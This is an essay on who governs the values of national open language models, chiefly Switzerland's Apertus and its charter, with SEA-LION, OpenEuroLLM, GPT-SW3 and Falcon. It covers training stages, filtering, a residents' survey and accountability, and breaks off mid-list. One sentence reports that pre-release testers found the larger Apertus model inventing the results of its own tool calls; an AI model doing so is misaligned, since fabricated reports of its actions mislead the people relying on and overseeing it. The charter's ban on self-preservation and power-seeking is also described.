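# Who governs the values of national and sovereign open language models

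## What national language models are and where values enter them

A large language model is a program that learns from a vast collection of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, translate and write. Most models in everyday use come from private companies in the United States and China. A national model, which many writers call a sovereign model, is one that a state, a public institution or a publicly funded consortium builds or pays for to serve a country or region. Switzerland, Sweden, Singapore, the European Union and the United Arab Emirates have each released at least one. All of these are open-weight, which means anyone can download their weights (the numbers that training adjusts, also called parameters) and run them. Some are fully open, which means their developers also publish the training data, code and methods.

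It is not always clear which models count as national. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, uses "government" to cover ministries, state-backed research bodies, and private firms over which a state has enough leverage to put national objectives first. It uses "building" to mean controlling how a model develops, whatever the legal form of the builder. By these definitions, a company such as France's Mistral might count. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) points out that the French and German governments supported the 2023 financing rounds of Mistral and its German counterpart, Aleph Alpha. But supporting a financing round gives a state far less influence over a model's answers than paying a university to train one. The Swiss, Swedish, Singaporean, European and Emirati models are all closer to public projects than to state-supported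 private companies.

The most common stated aim among the national projects Chavez surveyed was to protect national languages from models trained mainly on English. Some governments also fear that a foreign supplier will cut them off or raise its prices, and some want to attract engineers and investment. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025) traces the Swedish model partly to an ageing population, which leaves fewer people of working age, so the public sector needs help with its reports and records.

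Values enter language models along with culture. In 2023 Taiwan's national academy released a test version of a model for traditional Chinese, and when a user asked for the date of National Day, it gave China's, 1 October. Chavez suspects that training data from China contributed. Lu and colleagues argue more generally that language models influence how people frame an issue and what conclusions they consider reasonable, so a government that relies on a foreign model may give up control over how history or national identity is handled. The group includes people from AI Singapore and EPFL, which make two of the models in question, so this is the builders' own argument. It also leaves open who decides what the national norms are. Owning a model lets an institution keep the model's values in line with those norms, but in most countries people disagree about them.

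### The five models

Two federal technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The press release for the first version, *Apertus* (EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS, 2025), presents the model as a building block for chatbots, translation systems and teaching tools. The canton of Ticino now uses it to translate sensitive government documents, according to ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026), and a Basel newsroom uses a tool based on it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts.

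GPT-SW3 is the oldest of the five. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, trained it on text in the Nordic languages and English, some of it from Litteraturbanken, a free library of Swedish literature. A hospital group in the Halland region has tested it on tasks such as summarising medical records.

SEA-LION, from the national research programme AI Singapore, covers 11 languages used in Southeast Asia. It is one of two national model families under a S$70 million state programme (Tan, 2025, *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*). It launched in November 2023 (AI Singapore, *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges*). Montalan (2026), a member of the team, announced version 4.5 in May 2026. The hosting company Featherless AI lists its licence as MIT, one of the most permissive in use (*Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, 2026).

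OpenEuroLLM is a consortium of universities, research institutes and companies. It lists AI Sweden among its partners, so AI Sweden is involved in two of the five projects. KIberblick's *Prelude 9B* (2026) reports that the consortium's first official model, Prelude 9B, came out on 3 December 2026.

Falcon belongs to the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which Aletihad's *Technology Innovation Institute announces release of Falcon H1R 7B AI model* (2026) describes as the applied research arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council. Abu Dhabi is one of seven emirates in the UAE, so "national" fits Falcon only loosely. TII trained the early versions mostly on English text. CXO Insight Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's TII launches Falcon-H1 Arabic* (2026) reports the launch of an Arabic version in January 2026.

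| Model | Builder | Legal owner | Main funder | First release | Latest known release, late 2026 | Licence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus | ETH Zurich, EPFL, CSCS | None named in the release notices; the builders publish it | Swiss federal money, through the ETH Board | 2 September 2025 | Apertus 1.5, 24 July 2026 | Apache 2.0, plus an acceptable use policy |
| GPT-SW3 | AI Sweden, with research partners | No separate owner named; AI Sweden publishes it | Mostly undisclosed; about $560,000 from the Swedish government | 2022 | Versions based on Meta's Llama 3, 2024 | Open, in Chavez's listing |
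| SEA-LION | AI Singapore | No separate owner named; AI Singapore publishes it | Singapore government | November 2023 | Version 4.5, May 2026 | MIT for version 4.5, in Featherless AI's listing |
| OpenEuroLLM | European consortium | The partners, under standard EU grant terms | European Union (Digital Europe Programme), as co-funder | Prelude 9B, December 2026 | Prelude 9B | Apache 2.0 |
| Falcon | TII | TII, a body of the Abu Dhabi government | Abu Dhabi government; sum undisclosed | May 2023 | Falcon H1R 7B and Falcon-H1 Arabic, January 2026 | TII's own licence, adapted from Apache 2.0 |

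Ownership is the hardest column to fill because release notices list builders and funders but seldom a rights holder. Ownership matters much less under an open licence, since anyone may copy and alter the weights. It still matters when someone wants a decision about values reversed, because critics can alter their own copies, but only the people in charge of the official version decide what the next one contains.

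### One question through the stages of training

In March 2021, 51.2 per cent of Swiss voters backed a constitutional ban on face coverings in public, which took effect at the start of 2025. A language model's answer to whether a country should have such a ban depends on a series of decisions, most of them small and technical. The effects of these decisions on the answer are inferred from how each stage works, not measured.

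A team first decides whether to build on an existing model or train its own from scratch. The Swiss team trained Apertus 1.0 from scratch on 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and version 1.5 continues from those weights. OpenEuroLLM also trained its own weights. It copied the network architecture of Qwen 3, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, but this doesn't carry over Qwen's values, because the traces of a model's training data are in its weights. AI Singapore trained the first SEA-LION from scratch, built the second on Meta's Llama 3, and later moved to Qwen. According to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), Alibaba had trained the starting model for one version of SEA-LION 4 on 36 trillion tokens, and further training added 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, less than 0.3 per cent as much.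 Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) argues that a team that adapts an existing model inherits its cultural biases. The essay offers little measurement to support this, but the proportions make it plausible. On face coverings, for example, a team that starts from Qwen inherits a model already trained on a great deal of argument about Islam, security and women's dress, in a mix of languages that the team didn't choose.

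A team that trains from scratch makes that choice itself during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Even choosing the mix of languages is a decision about values. About 40 per cent of the pretraining data for Apertus 1.0 is in languages other than English. For Prelude, English, mathematics and code together make up 80 per cent, according to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*. French writers tend to discuss face coverings in terms of secularism, which American writers mostly do not, so the more English there is in a model's training data, the more likely the model is to treat face coverings as a question of individual religious liberty.

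Then comes filtering, and with it the decision about what counts as toxic. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe the Swiss procedure closely enough to follow:

- They took a collection of texts with toxicity scores on five dimensions: bias by race or origin, bias by gender or sexuality, religious bias, bias against disability, and violence and abuse.
- Any text with a total score above zero counted as toxic.
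- On these examples they trained a separate classifier for each of nine languages, and ran it over the web pages they had collected.
- In each language they removed the 5 per cent of documents with the highest predicted scores.

The filter removes the same fraction of pages in each of the nine languages, regardless of how toxic the pages in that language are. Much of the angriest writing in favour of a ban on veiling is hostile to Muslims, and the religious-bias dimension should catch a good part of it, leaving the calmer secularist and security arguments. Many people would welcome that. But the filter may also remove accounts by veiled women who quote the abuse they have received, because a classifier that scores a whole document has trouble telling quotation from assertion. The nine languages also exclude Arabic and Turkish, in which much of the argument about veiling takes place.

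Rules with quite different purposes have similar side effects. To respect site owners' consent, the Swiss team removed every site that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, even from older copies of the web. This removed roughly 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of those in other languages. Since many newspapers block AI crawlers, the rule has probably reduced reported journalism more than opinionated blogging.

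After pretraining, a model can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question. Prelude is at this stage. Given the question about face coverings, it might produce an essay, a list of further exam questions, or a quarrel from a web forum. Its developers warn that it has no refusal behaviour and that nobody should deploy it as a chatbot without further training. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the team collects example questions with good answers, and the model learns to reply in the same manner. The team has to decide what makes an answer good. For political questions, the model learns to give the arguments on each side or to decline, depending on what the examples do.

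Little of this stage directly concerns national values, as the Swiss examples show. Of about 4.2 million examples for Apertus 1.0, some 46,000 concern Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, and about 6,000 concern Swiss German dialects. These mostly teach translation and usage. Only 226 examples, roughly one in 18,500, come from the charter, the published principles for the model's behaviour. The rest are largely general conversation, mathematics, code and multilingual questions from collections that other developers had released. The team settled the mixture over eight rounds, checking each against benchmarks, so its choice of benchmarks also influenced which examples stayed.

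In the next stage, preference alignment, the model produces answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely and the poorly rated ones less likely. The Apertus 1.0 team used two scorers. Ordinary questions went to a ready-made reward model, which approximates general human preference. Controversial ones went to a judge model, a language model instructed to rate answers by the charter. Qwen3-32B, the Alibaba model on which AI Singapore built a version of SEA-LION 4, sorted the questions. A question counted as controversial if a person's ideological commitments shape the answer, often with no neutral answer available. The team compared several candidate prompts and models for the sorting, using 800 labels from human volunteers.

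"Should a country ban face coverings?" is controversial by that test, so the charter would govern the scoring. "Do bans on face coverings improve public safety?" reads like a factual question and could easily go to the reward model, which contains no Swiss principles. Two people who ask about the same law in slightly different words may therefore get answers shaped by different standards. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes more stages for version 1.5, including reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers before the alignment steps, but the broad order of fine-tuning and then alignment is the same.

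The last step, which takes no training, is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that whoever runs a chatbot places before every conversation. LM Studio's *Apertus v1.5*, a page from the maker of a program for running models on one's own computer, prints a long one for the Swiss model. Much of it is about accuracy and tone, and it forbids the letter ß in German. Some lines are political, such as "Build consensus over winner-take-all outcomes" and others that call for neutral presentation, gradual rather than abrupt change, and alignment with Swiss constitutional values. These instructions conflict on face coverings. The Swiss constitution contains the ban but also protects freedom of religion, and a referendum won with 51.2 per cent is closer to winner-take-all than to consensus. A model that follows the prompt could defend the ban as constitutional, regret how it was adopted,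 or present both cases without choosing between them. Any company or ministry that runs Apertus can also replace the prompt, so the official team controls this step only for people who keep its wording.

### Reflecting a public and answering to it

A few researchers can set a 5 per cent threshold or define "controversial" in an afternoon, and most users will never hear about it. Whether that is a problem depends on what happens when somebody objects.

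The public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability in "Analysing and Assessing Accountability" (2007) as a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an auditor, a professional body or, more weakly, the press and the public. Consequences must be possible, but they need not follow in any given case. Applying this definition to the toxicity filter means identifying who can ask why the cut-off is 5 per cent and expect an answer, who can judge that answer inadequate, and who can then make the team change the next version or lose its funding.

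In February 2026, the Singaporean member of parliament He Ting Ru asked the responsible minister in writing whether the programme behind SEA-LION had met its objectives and how the ministry measured its progress. The ministry published the question with its answer (MDDI, 2026). Through her, a parliament with some power over the budget questioned a ministry that had to respond. She asked about the programme's results but not about whose values the model carries.

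A team can publish everything about its model without having to answer for it. The Swiss team documents its work so fully that a journalist in Zurich can find the 5 per cent threshold, download the classifiers and try them on her own articles, but the licence doesn't oblige anyone to reply to her findings. Bovens likewise argues that transparency in government helps a forum do its work but falls short of accountability without one.

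Reflecting a population's opinions is also different from being accountable to that population, though discussion of national models often conflates the two. Suppose a model favoured banning face coverings in 51.2 per cent of conversations and opposed it in the rest. It would closely match the Swiss vote of 2021, but no voter would have authorised it, and nobody would have a duty to update it if opinion shifted by 2030. Conversely, a public body that answers to parliament might decide, and defend in committee, that the national model should never take a side on the rights of a religious minority, whatever the polls show. Its makers would then be accountable for a model that reflected majority opinion poorly. Researchers can measure how closely a model matches public opinion by giving it survey questions, but to find out whether anyone has to answer to that public, they must examine the rules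 and practice of the institution behind the model.

One view is that the builders of a national model should answer to the country's citizens, who pay for the model and are affected by its answers. Citizens could approve its principles and object to particular decisions through a vote, a consultation or a panel of ordinary people. A practical difficulty is that few citizens will have a view on a reward model. There is also an objection of principle, because a majority with the power to decide what the model says about face coverings could decide against the people who wear them.

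Others want the builders to answer to governments. This is the easiest arrangement to enforce, because a ministry can demand reports and withdraw funds, which no panel of citizens can do. In a democracy, voters can also remove the ministers. But the arrangement gives the state a way to steer what people read about its own laws, and where voters cannot remove the government, as in Abu Dhabi, accountability stops with the rulers.

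The third position leaves the decisions with research teams, who answer mainly to their peers and their universities' rules. These teams understand what a threshold or a judge model does, and their distance from ministers protects the model from political orders. But while peer reviewers are good at catching a badly trained classifier, they have no special standing to say whether "religious bias" was the right thing to train it on.

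## The case for answering to citizens: Switzerland's Apertus and its charter

Swiss citizens can vote on national questions four times a year, and the federal constitution cannot change without their consent. If the public ever decides a language model's values, Switzerland is a likely place for it to happen. The Apertus team has taken some steps toward this by writing its principles in a charter, asking a sample of residents whether they agreed with them, and promising to open the text to wider participation later.

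### The argument for citizen authority

Imanol Schlag, one of the three leads of Apertus, bases his argument on the power held by those who train models. In his slides, *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (Schlag, 2026), he describes AI as infrastructure on a par with electricity and communications networks, and writes that whoever trains a model "decides its values and refusals". He lists leaving a model's behaviour to a few people "behind closed doors" as one of the AI industry's untrustworthy practices.

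The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier have argued for publicly built AI since shortly after ChatGPT came out. In *Rewiring Democracy Now*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) want development to be "responsive to public demands and civic principles, rather than tuned for private profit". They compare public AI to public water and electricity agencies, which must accept political oversight because everybody depends on them.

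The case for answering to citizens starts with the fact that Swiss taxpayers paid for Apertus and Swiss officials have started to use it, so people will encounter its judgements in public services where they can't choose another provider. Whether a chatbot should prefer compromise to majority rule is a question of values, and a doctorate in machine learning gives nobody a better claim to answer it. A team can't avoid the question by using a ready-made reward model, because it would then be adopting somebody else's answer. Hernández-Cano and colleagues make this point when they explain why they wrote a charter, citing evidence that people in different countries want noticeably different things from a chatbot.

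Much of this case shows only that private companies shouldn't decide a model's values alone. Metagov, the nonprofit behind a public website that offers Apertus, presents the model as a demonstration that open models and public institutions can together provide an alternative to corporate monopolies. That argument is about who owns the model, and a public institution can ignore the public just as a company can. Sanders and Schneier acknowledge this gap. They call full public accountability the "maximalist" version of their idea and do not think Apertus has reached it.

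### From the Federal Council to the project team

On paper, a chain of authority connects Swiss voters to the people who wrote the charter. Voters elect Parliament, which elects the Federal Council, the seven-member national government. The Federal Council appoints the ETH Board and the presidents of the two federal universities. It also sets strategic objectives for the group of federal research institutions, while Parliament approves their funding. The Board supervises this group, the ETH Domain, which consists of ETH Zurich, EPFL and four research institutes (Swisscom, 2025). The supercomputing centre, CSCS, is a unit of ETH Zurich.

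Apertus is part of the Swiss AI Initiative, led by ETH Zurich and EPFL. EPFL's *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI* describes the initiative's aim as pooling the knowledge of around a dozen Swiss universities. The ETH Board funds it, with a contribution from Swisscom, the country's largest telecoms company. The Swiss Confederation owns just over half of Swisscom.

Most of the support comes as computing time. Sanders and Schneier report grants of ten million GPU hours a year on Alps, the CSCS supercomputer (a GPU hour is one hour's work by one AI chip). They value that much time at between $36 million and $100 million at commercial prices. Schlag estimates that the first version took about ten million hours including all its experiments, with six million spent on the final training run. Xu and colleagues report that version 1.5 had an allocation of nine million hours under a CSCS grant.

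This line of authority controls budgets, appointments and broad strategy, but not the wording of a charter. Swiss law guarantees freedom of research at the federal universities, so a minister who disliked a clause could not readily order a professor to delete it. The distance is also deliberate. Sanders and Schneier, who interviewed Schlag in November 2025, report that the scientists did not want obligations to political bodies or to give up decisions about their own project. CSCS could in principle refuse computing time to a model whose principles it objected to. But its director, Thomas Schulthess, is one of the project's twelve advisers and several of its engineers are contributors, so CSCS is too involved in the project to be a good outside judge of it.

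Sanders and Schneier state that the Apertus team drafted the charter. In their account of the drafting, Hernández-Cano and colleagues write "we" and name no individual. About a hundred people signed that report, all from universities and research centres except two lawyers from the firm Vischer. None lists an affiliation with a ministry, a canton, a party or a citizens' group. Schlag's complaint that a few people write the rules for a model's behaviour therefore applies to Apertus too, although anyone can read the Apertus charter.

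### What the charter contains

Version 1.0 of the charter is dated August 2025, one month before the model's first release. It runs a little over two pages and has 68 numbered clauses in 11 articles. The last two columns of the table come from the team's survey of residents and show the percentage who thought chatbots should always follow each article and the agreement rate the team published.

| Article | Clauses | Main demands on the model | "Always", % | Agreement, % |
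| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Response Quality | 6 | Helpful, accurate, proportionate answers; correctness before style | 75.2 | 99.4 |
| 2. Knowledge and Reasoning Standards | 8 | Evidence, visible reasoning, open uncertainty | 87.1 | 99.4 |
| 3. Respectful Communication | 9 | Courtesy across cultures; no taking sides too early | 70.3 | 95.4 |
| 4. Preventing Harm | 7 | Refusal of dangerous requests; protection of vulnerable people | 91.3 | 98.9 |
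| 5. Resolving Value Conflicts | 8 | Open trade-offs; the least invasive option that works | 67.6 | 97.5 |
| 6. Professional Competence Boundaries | 5 | Background on law, medicine and finance, but no licensed advice | 61.8 | 92.6 |
| 7. Collective Decision-Making | 8 | Consensus, subsidiarity, gradual change, neutral information | 61.0 | 94.9 |
| 8. Autonomy and Personal Boundaries | 3 | Respect for independent judgement and privacy | 72.6 | 96.4 |
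| 9. Long-term Orientation and Sustainability | 5 | Attention to effects over several generations | 59.5 | 93.6 |
| 10. Human Agency | 3 | Human control; no self-preservation or power-seeking | 70.2 | 96.7 |
| 11. AI Identity and Limits | 6 | Honesty about being an AI and about what it can do | 66.1 | 95.8 |

The word "Swiss" occurs only in the charter's title and preamble. Most of the clauses could have come from any developer. Clause 1.1 asks for responses that are "helpful, harmless, and honest", a formula the American company Anthropic popularised in 2021. The ban on self-preservation and power-seeking in clause 10.2 reflects a common worry among AI safety researchers everywhere. Clause 5.5, on the least invasive option, resembles the principle of proportionality in the Swiss constitution, but German and EU law have that principle too.

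The Swiss material is mostly in Article 7:

- Under clause 7.1 the model should "prioritize building consensus rather than promoting winner-take-all outcomes". This matches the habits of Swiss government, in which the largest parties share the seats of the Federal Council whoever wins the election.
- Under clause 7.5 it should "prefer local and decentralized solutions" and apply subsidiarity, the rule that a higher level of government acts only where a lower one can't do the job.
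- Under clause 7.6 it should encourage "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts".

Several of the charter's clauses concern neutrality. Clause 7.4 requires neutral information, with facts kept separate from advocacy, which is a common rule. Clause 3.7 more unusually requires the model to "avoid taking sides too soon", so that both it and the user can act as intermediaries. This is close to how Swiss diplomats describe their own work. Clause 4.7 combines support for humanitarian efforts with "principled neutrality". Ten of the 68 clauses concern neutrality if all eight in Article 7 are counted along with 3.7 and 4.7. That count is generous, because some of Article 7 requires only a fair hearing of different views.

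The charter contains oddly little about direct democracy, which Hernández-Cano and colleagues count among the traditions it incorporates. No clause mentions a popular vote, an initiative or a referendum, and clause 7.1 fits badly with all three.

A clause can be typically Swiss and still be controversial in Switzerland. Before the 2021 vote on face coverings, the Federal Council opposed a national ban partly because it wanted to leave the matter to the cantons, two of which, Ticino and St Gallen, already had bans. Clause 7.5 leans towards the Council's position, which lost the vote. Women's suffrage is a harder case, with local decision-making and gradual change on one side and equal rights on the other. In April 1990 the men of the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden voted again to exclude women from cantonal votes, and in November the Federal Supreme Court overruled them. The charter does mention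 fundamental rights, in clause 3.8. When values conflict, Article 5 calls for admitting the conflict, explaining the trade-off and keeping as much of each principle as possible, but it does not settle which principle should prevail.

The choice of principles matters more in Apertus because, as Schlag notes, its training used no direct human feedback. No Swiss resident scored the model's answers, so the charter was the main way Swiss opinion could influence this stage of training.

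### The survey of residents

To check the charter against public opinion, Hernández-Cano and colleagues surveyed 163 people they describe as Swiss residents, recruited through the paid-study website Prolific and ETH Zurich's Decision Sciences Lab. Each respondent read all 11 articles in full, one at a time and in random order. The researchers presented each article as "a hypothetical principle" for "an AI chatbot (like ChatGPT)" and asked to what extent chatbots should follow it. The five possible answers ranged from "always/definitely yes" to "always/definitely not", with "neutral/unsure" in the middle. The researchers dropped respondents who failed a basic attention check and report that about 88 per cent passed.

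On average, 97.3 per cent of the people who took a side agreed with the charter's articles, leaving out neutral answers. Strong disagreement made up 0.3 per cent of the answers. The article on professional boundaries had the lowest agreement, at 92.6 per cent. The team took the results as grounds for confidence that the charter "captures shared Swiss values".

The published figures are slightly inconsistent. The 11 printed agreement rates average 96.4 per cent, not the published 97.3. Rates recalculated from the printed shares of answers average 96.9. If neutral answers are included in the total, about 91 per cent of all answers favoured the principles.

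The number of respondents is also odd. If 88 per cent of 163 people passed the check, about 143 remained, which is presumably where Sanders and Schneier got their figure of about 140. But one person out of 143 is 0.7 per cent, and the results contain several entries of 0.5 per cent, which are possible only with at least 182 respondents. The row for Article 3 fits 185 answers exactly: 130 "always", 39 "usually", 9 neutral, 6 "usually not" and 1 "definitely not". Since 163 is 88 per cent of 185, most likely 185 people took the survey, 163 passed the check, and the printed shares include those who failed. If the team calculated the agreement rates from the smaller group, that could also explain why they don't match the shares printed beside them.

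These slips change the average by about a point, and a large majority approved of every article whichever figures are used. The makeup of the sample is a bigger problem. People who sign up for paid online studies or university experiments tend to be younger and better educated than the population, and the team's account gives no breakdown by age, language region or political views. The survey also sampled residents, whether or not they were citizens, and more than a quarter of the people who live in Switzerland hold only a foreign passport and cannot vote in federal ballots. Including them seems right for a model that they also pay for and use, but it makes the survey different from a small referendum.

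In a second task, respondents ranked the 11 principles by importance. Article 2, on facts and reasoning, came first by a wide margin, and Articles 4 and 10, on harm and human control, also ranked high. Collective decision-making, the subject of Article 7, was among the lowest, together with long-term orientation and the resolution of value conflicts. The first survey had a similar result, with only Article 9 receiving a smaller share of "always" answers than Article 7. So respondents cared most about the principles that any developer would write and less about the article with the most Swiss material. A low rank doesn't mean they rejected that article, since some principle has to come last, and people who have lived with consensus politics all their lives may not think a chatbot needs to be told about it.

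The survey also had no comparison group abroad. People in Vienna or Boston might well approve of accuracy, courtesy and refusing to help with violence at the same rate. The survey would then be useful evidence that the charter is widely acceptable, but not evidence of anything particular to Switzerland.

### Whether approval of a finished text authorises it

A principle can easily win high approval when respondents are shown no alternative. For clause 7.6, on careful steps, the obvious alternative is for the model to present gradual and radical proposals on equal terms and leave the choice to the user, but respondents never saw that option. They also couldn't reject clause 7.6 on its own, because they gave a single answer for each article. Someone who liked neutral information but disliked gradualism had to give one answer covering both.

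Respondents also were not asked to decide a hard case. In 1989, 35.6 per cent of Swiss voters supported an initiative to abolish the army. Suppose a supporter of the same idea asks Apertus today for help with a campaign speech. Clause 7.6 suggests that the model should nudge the user towards something less abrupt, but under clause 8.1 it should also avoid paternalism. People who approve of both clauses in the abstract could easily disagree about how Apertus should respond, and only such disagreements would show what their approval meant in practice.

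The wording of the question also matters, because it referred to ChatGPT and a hypothetical principle, but not to a Swiss model or any consequence of the answers. Someone can like a hypothetical rule without giving a particular group of researchers permission to apply it.

The best reply comes from Swiss practice. In April 1999 the Swiss voted on a completely revised federal constitution. Officials had drafted it, Parliament had amended it, and voters could only accept or reject it as a whole. About 59 per cent voted yes, and few people think the constitution lacks authority because the public didn't write it. Almost nobody who votes on a law has helped to draft it. If a yes-or-no vote on a finished text can authorise a constitution of almost 200 articles, a survey on the charter's 11 short articles might seem more than enough.

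The comparison with the 1999 vote helps the charter less than it first appears to. In 1999 every citizen could vote after a public campaign, and rejection would have left the old constitution in force. Swiss procedure can also provide the missing alternative, since Parliament can answer a popular initiative with a counter-proposal and let voters choose between the two. As in ratification, disapproval in the survey could have had an effect. Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that they ran the survey partly to make sure the principles were suitable for training, so they would probably have rewritten an article that 60 per cent of respondents disliked. But they published no threshold for doing so, and they would have made the decision themselves.

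The team could fairly argue, more modestly, that the first version needed some principles before any public process existed, and that a quick survey was better than guessing. The survey is decent evidence that the charter would not offend most residents. But the authority for the contestable clauses, those on gradual change and local solutions, still comes from the people who wrote them.

### The promised revision and the new name

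The team seems to have known the survey was only a start. The charter's preamble promises "participatory refinement". Hernández-Cano and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the Swiss AI Initiative planned to open the text to other institutions, communities and stakeholders, who would develop the principles together through a "democratized process".

In February 2026 Sanders and Schneier still described this as an intention. In May, Schlag's slides presented the charter as "our current view on how AI models ought to behave". Version 1.5 followed in July. Xu and colleagues refer to the 2025 report for the charter that guided its training, which suggests that the text had not changed. Their chapter on governance describes a good deal of outside participation, all of it technical, but no public revision of the charter. Fifteen organisations, with roughly 50 engineers and experts, tried the model a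 month before release and checked whether it was ready to deploy. They found faults, including one that let the larger model invent the results of its own tool calls.

Xu and colleagues use the term "open values". The principles are public, and a deployer who disagrees with one can see what to change and retrain the model. This is an advantage over most commercial models, whose alignment data and objectives are secret. But retraining changes only the deployer's own copy, and a retired teacher in Chur who thinks clause 7.6 is wrong has no means to do it.

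The charter's title did change. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), the release announcement from the service that offers the model internationally, refers to the "Apertus Charter (formerly known as the Swiss AI Charter)" and gives no reason. One possible reason is that a charter named after one country might look out of place in a model meant for everyone. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science*, the home page of Apertus, advertises a global foundation to build on. Schlag counted more than 2.7 million downloads by May 2026, which is a lot for a country of nine million people even if many were repeat downloads. In February AI Singapore was planning to base a coming release of SEA-LION on Apertus, according to Sanders and Schneier.

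If that is the reason, citizen authority faces a difficulty that has little to do with surveys. The people who use Apertus and the people who pay for it are increasingly different groups. A Swiss vote on the charter would give Swiss taxpayers a say over answers that a student in Jakarta might read, while a worldwide consultation would give people abroad a say over a model built with Swiss federal money. The new name makes the charter slightly less Swiss, though the Swiss public was the only one with a clear claim to it.

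Switzerland already has ways to consult people. In December 2025, digitalswitzerland, an association of companies and public bodies, used an online participation platform to open a consultation on a national AI action plan. It invited business, researchers, officials and civil society to criticise unfinished drafts, and a second round began in January 2026. The consultation covered national strategy, not the charter, but the same method would work for the charter's 68 clauses. There is also now a cooperative, the Swiss Public Inference Utility, founded to work with the Swiss AI Initiative on offering the model as a service. Swiss law gives each member of a cooperative one vote, so the members could one day have some control over how the service runs Apertus, though not over how the universities train it.

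### What a deliberating public would add

A survey records what people think without preparation. A deliberative assembly gives a group of people, often chosen by lot, time and information, then asks them to debate the question before they decide. Two experiments outside Switzerland show what this kind of deliberation could look like for a language model.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. Participants voted on one another's statements online and could add their own, and Anthropic trained a test model on the result. The company estimated that the public's principles overlapped with its own by only about half. This is a useful comparison with the Swiss 97.3 per cent, because the participants would probably have approved of most of the company's list if they had been shown it, yet they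 produced a rather different one when they could write it themselves. The exercise was still closer to a large online poll than to an assembly, and Anthropic kept control of the process and of how it used the outcome.

Taiwan has come nearer to real deliberation. Its digital ministry joined the same nonprofit's programme of "alignment assemblies" in 2023. In March 2024 it sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen numbers and selected about 450 volunteers to form a group that resembled the population. They spent a day in small online groups discussing how platforms and AI tools should deal with false information. They did not write a charter for TAIDE, the language model that Taiwan's government funds. The assembly therefore shows that a government can organise public deliberation on an AI question, but not whether the results could be faithfully turned into training data.

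For Apertus, an assembly would make most sense for the ten or so clauses on which Swiss people plausibly disagree. It wouldn't be needed to decide whether answers should be accurate. The panel could compare alternative answers in cases like the army speech, and the team could publish its reasons wherever it departed from the panel's advice. This would cost very little compared with the computing time. But whoever convenes an assembly chooses the questions and the experts, and people willing to spend a Saturday discussing chatbots are not typical, even if they were invited by lottery. The majority problem would also remain, because a panel drawn fairly from the Swiss population would include almost nobody who wears a face veil.

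## The case for answering to governments: SEA-LION and OpenEuroLLM

A government can pay the builders of a national model, replace them and change the law they work under, while a panel of citizens can only advise them. Public agencies designed the programmes that fund SEA-LION and OpenEuroLLM, so these two projects are a good test of whether governments should set a model's priorities.

### The argument for government authority

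Much of the argument is about money. A ministry that funds a language model must give up other spending in a budget that parliament approves, then defend that choice to parliament and voters. A citizens' panel or a research team never has to weigh a language model against other public spending, such as a hospital.

Governments also have centuries of practice at shaping languages. In 1539 King Francis I of France signed an ordinance at Villers-Cotterêts that made French the language of his courts. *Large language models as attributes of statehood* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) puts language models in this tradition. Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decisions, argues that states needed a coherent way to announce their decisions, and that many codified a national language only after the state existed. States still spend sums on their languages that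 few companies would spend for so few customers. Slovakia has given its national collection of texts about €30,000 a year since 2002, Estonia spends close to €1 million a year on language resources, and Lithuania spends almost €10 million. In 2022 Spain allocated €1 billion over five years to a plan that also covers Basque, Galician, Valencian and Catalan.

A government may also protect minorities better than a popular vote would. Ministries act under constitutions and human rights treaties. In many countries, a woman who wears a face veil can take the state to court, but she can't sue her neighbours for outvoting her on what a chatbot should say.

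The main objection comes from the same history. Kayser-Bril recounts that in the mid-1930s Moscow imposed the Cyrillic alphabet on the other languages of the Soviet Union because it regarded foreign-looking scripts as seditious. Singapore's policies were milder. From 1979 the government campaigned for Mandarin and against Hokkien, Teochew and Cantonese, and broadcasters phased out programmes in those dialects. From 2000 it also campaigned against Singlish, the local form of English. Yet in January 2024 the communications ministry told Parliament that SEA-LION's training data included Singlish (MCI, 2024), and the state now pays for a second model family, MERaLiON, that handles some Chinese dialects. A government that can preserve a language can also suppress it, and it may regret doing so only when few children still speak the language. The case for government authority therefore depends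 on how well people can make a government change its mind.

### The channels open to a government

A government has at least six ways to influence a model's values, and most of them don't involve an order about any particular answer.

- It can write the mandate, the statement of what the model is for and whom it should serve.
- It can attach conditions to funding, such as milestones, audits or open release, and stop paying if the builders don't meet them.
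- It can appoint the people who run the institute, who then hire the people who choose the data.
- It can grant access to data. Ministries hold laws, textbooks and archives. According to Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models*, the builders of Malaysia's ILMU model draw on educational and government materials.
- It can set terms when it buys. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and the order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out.
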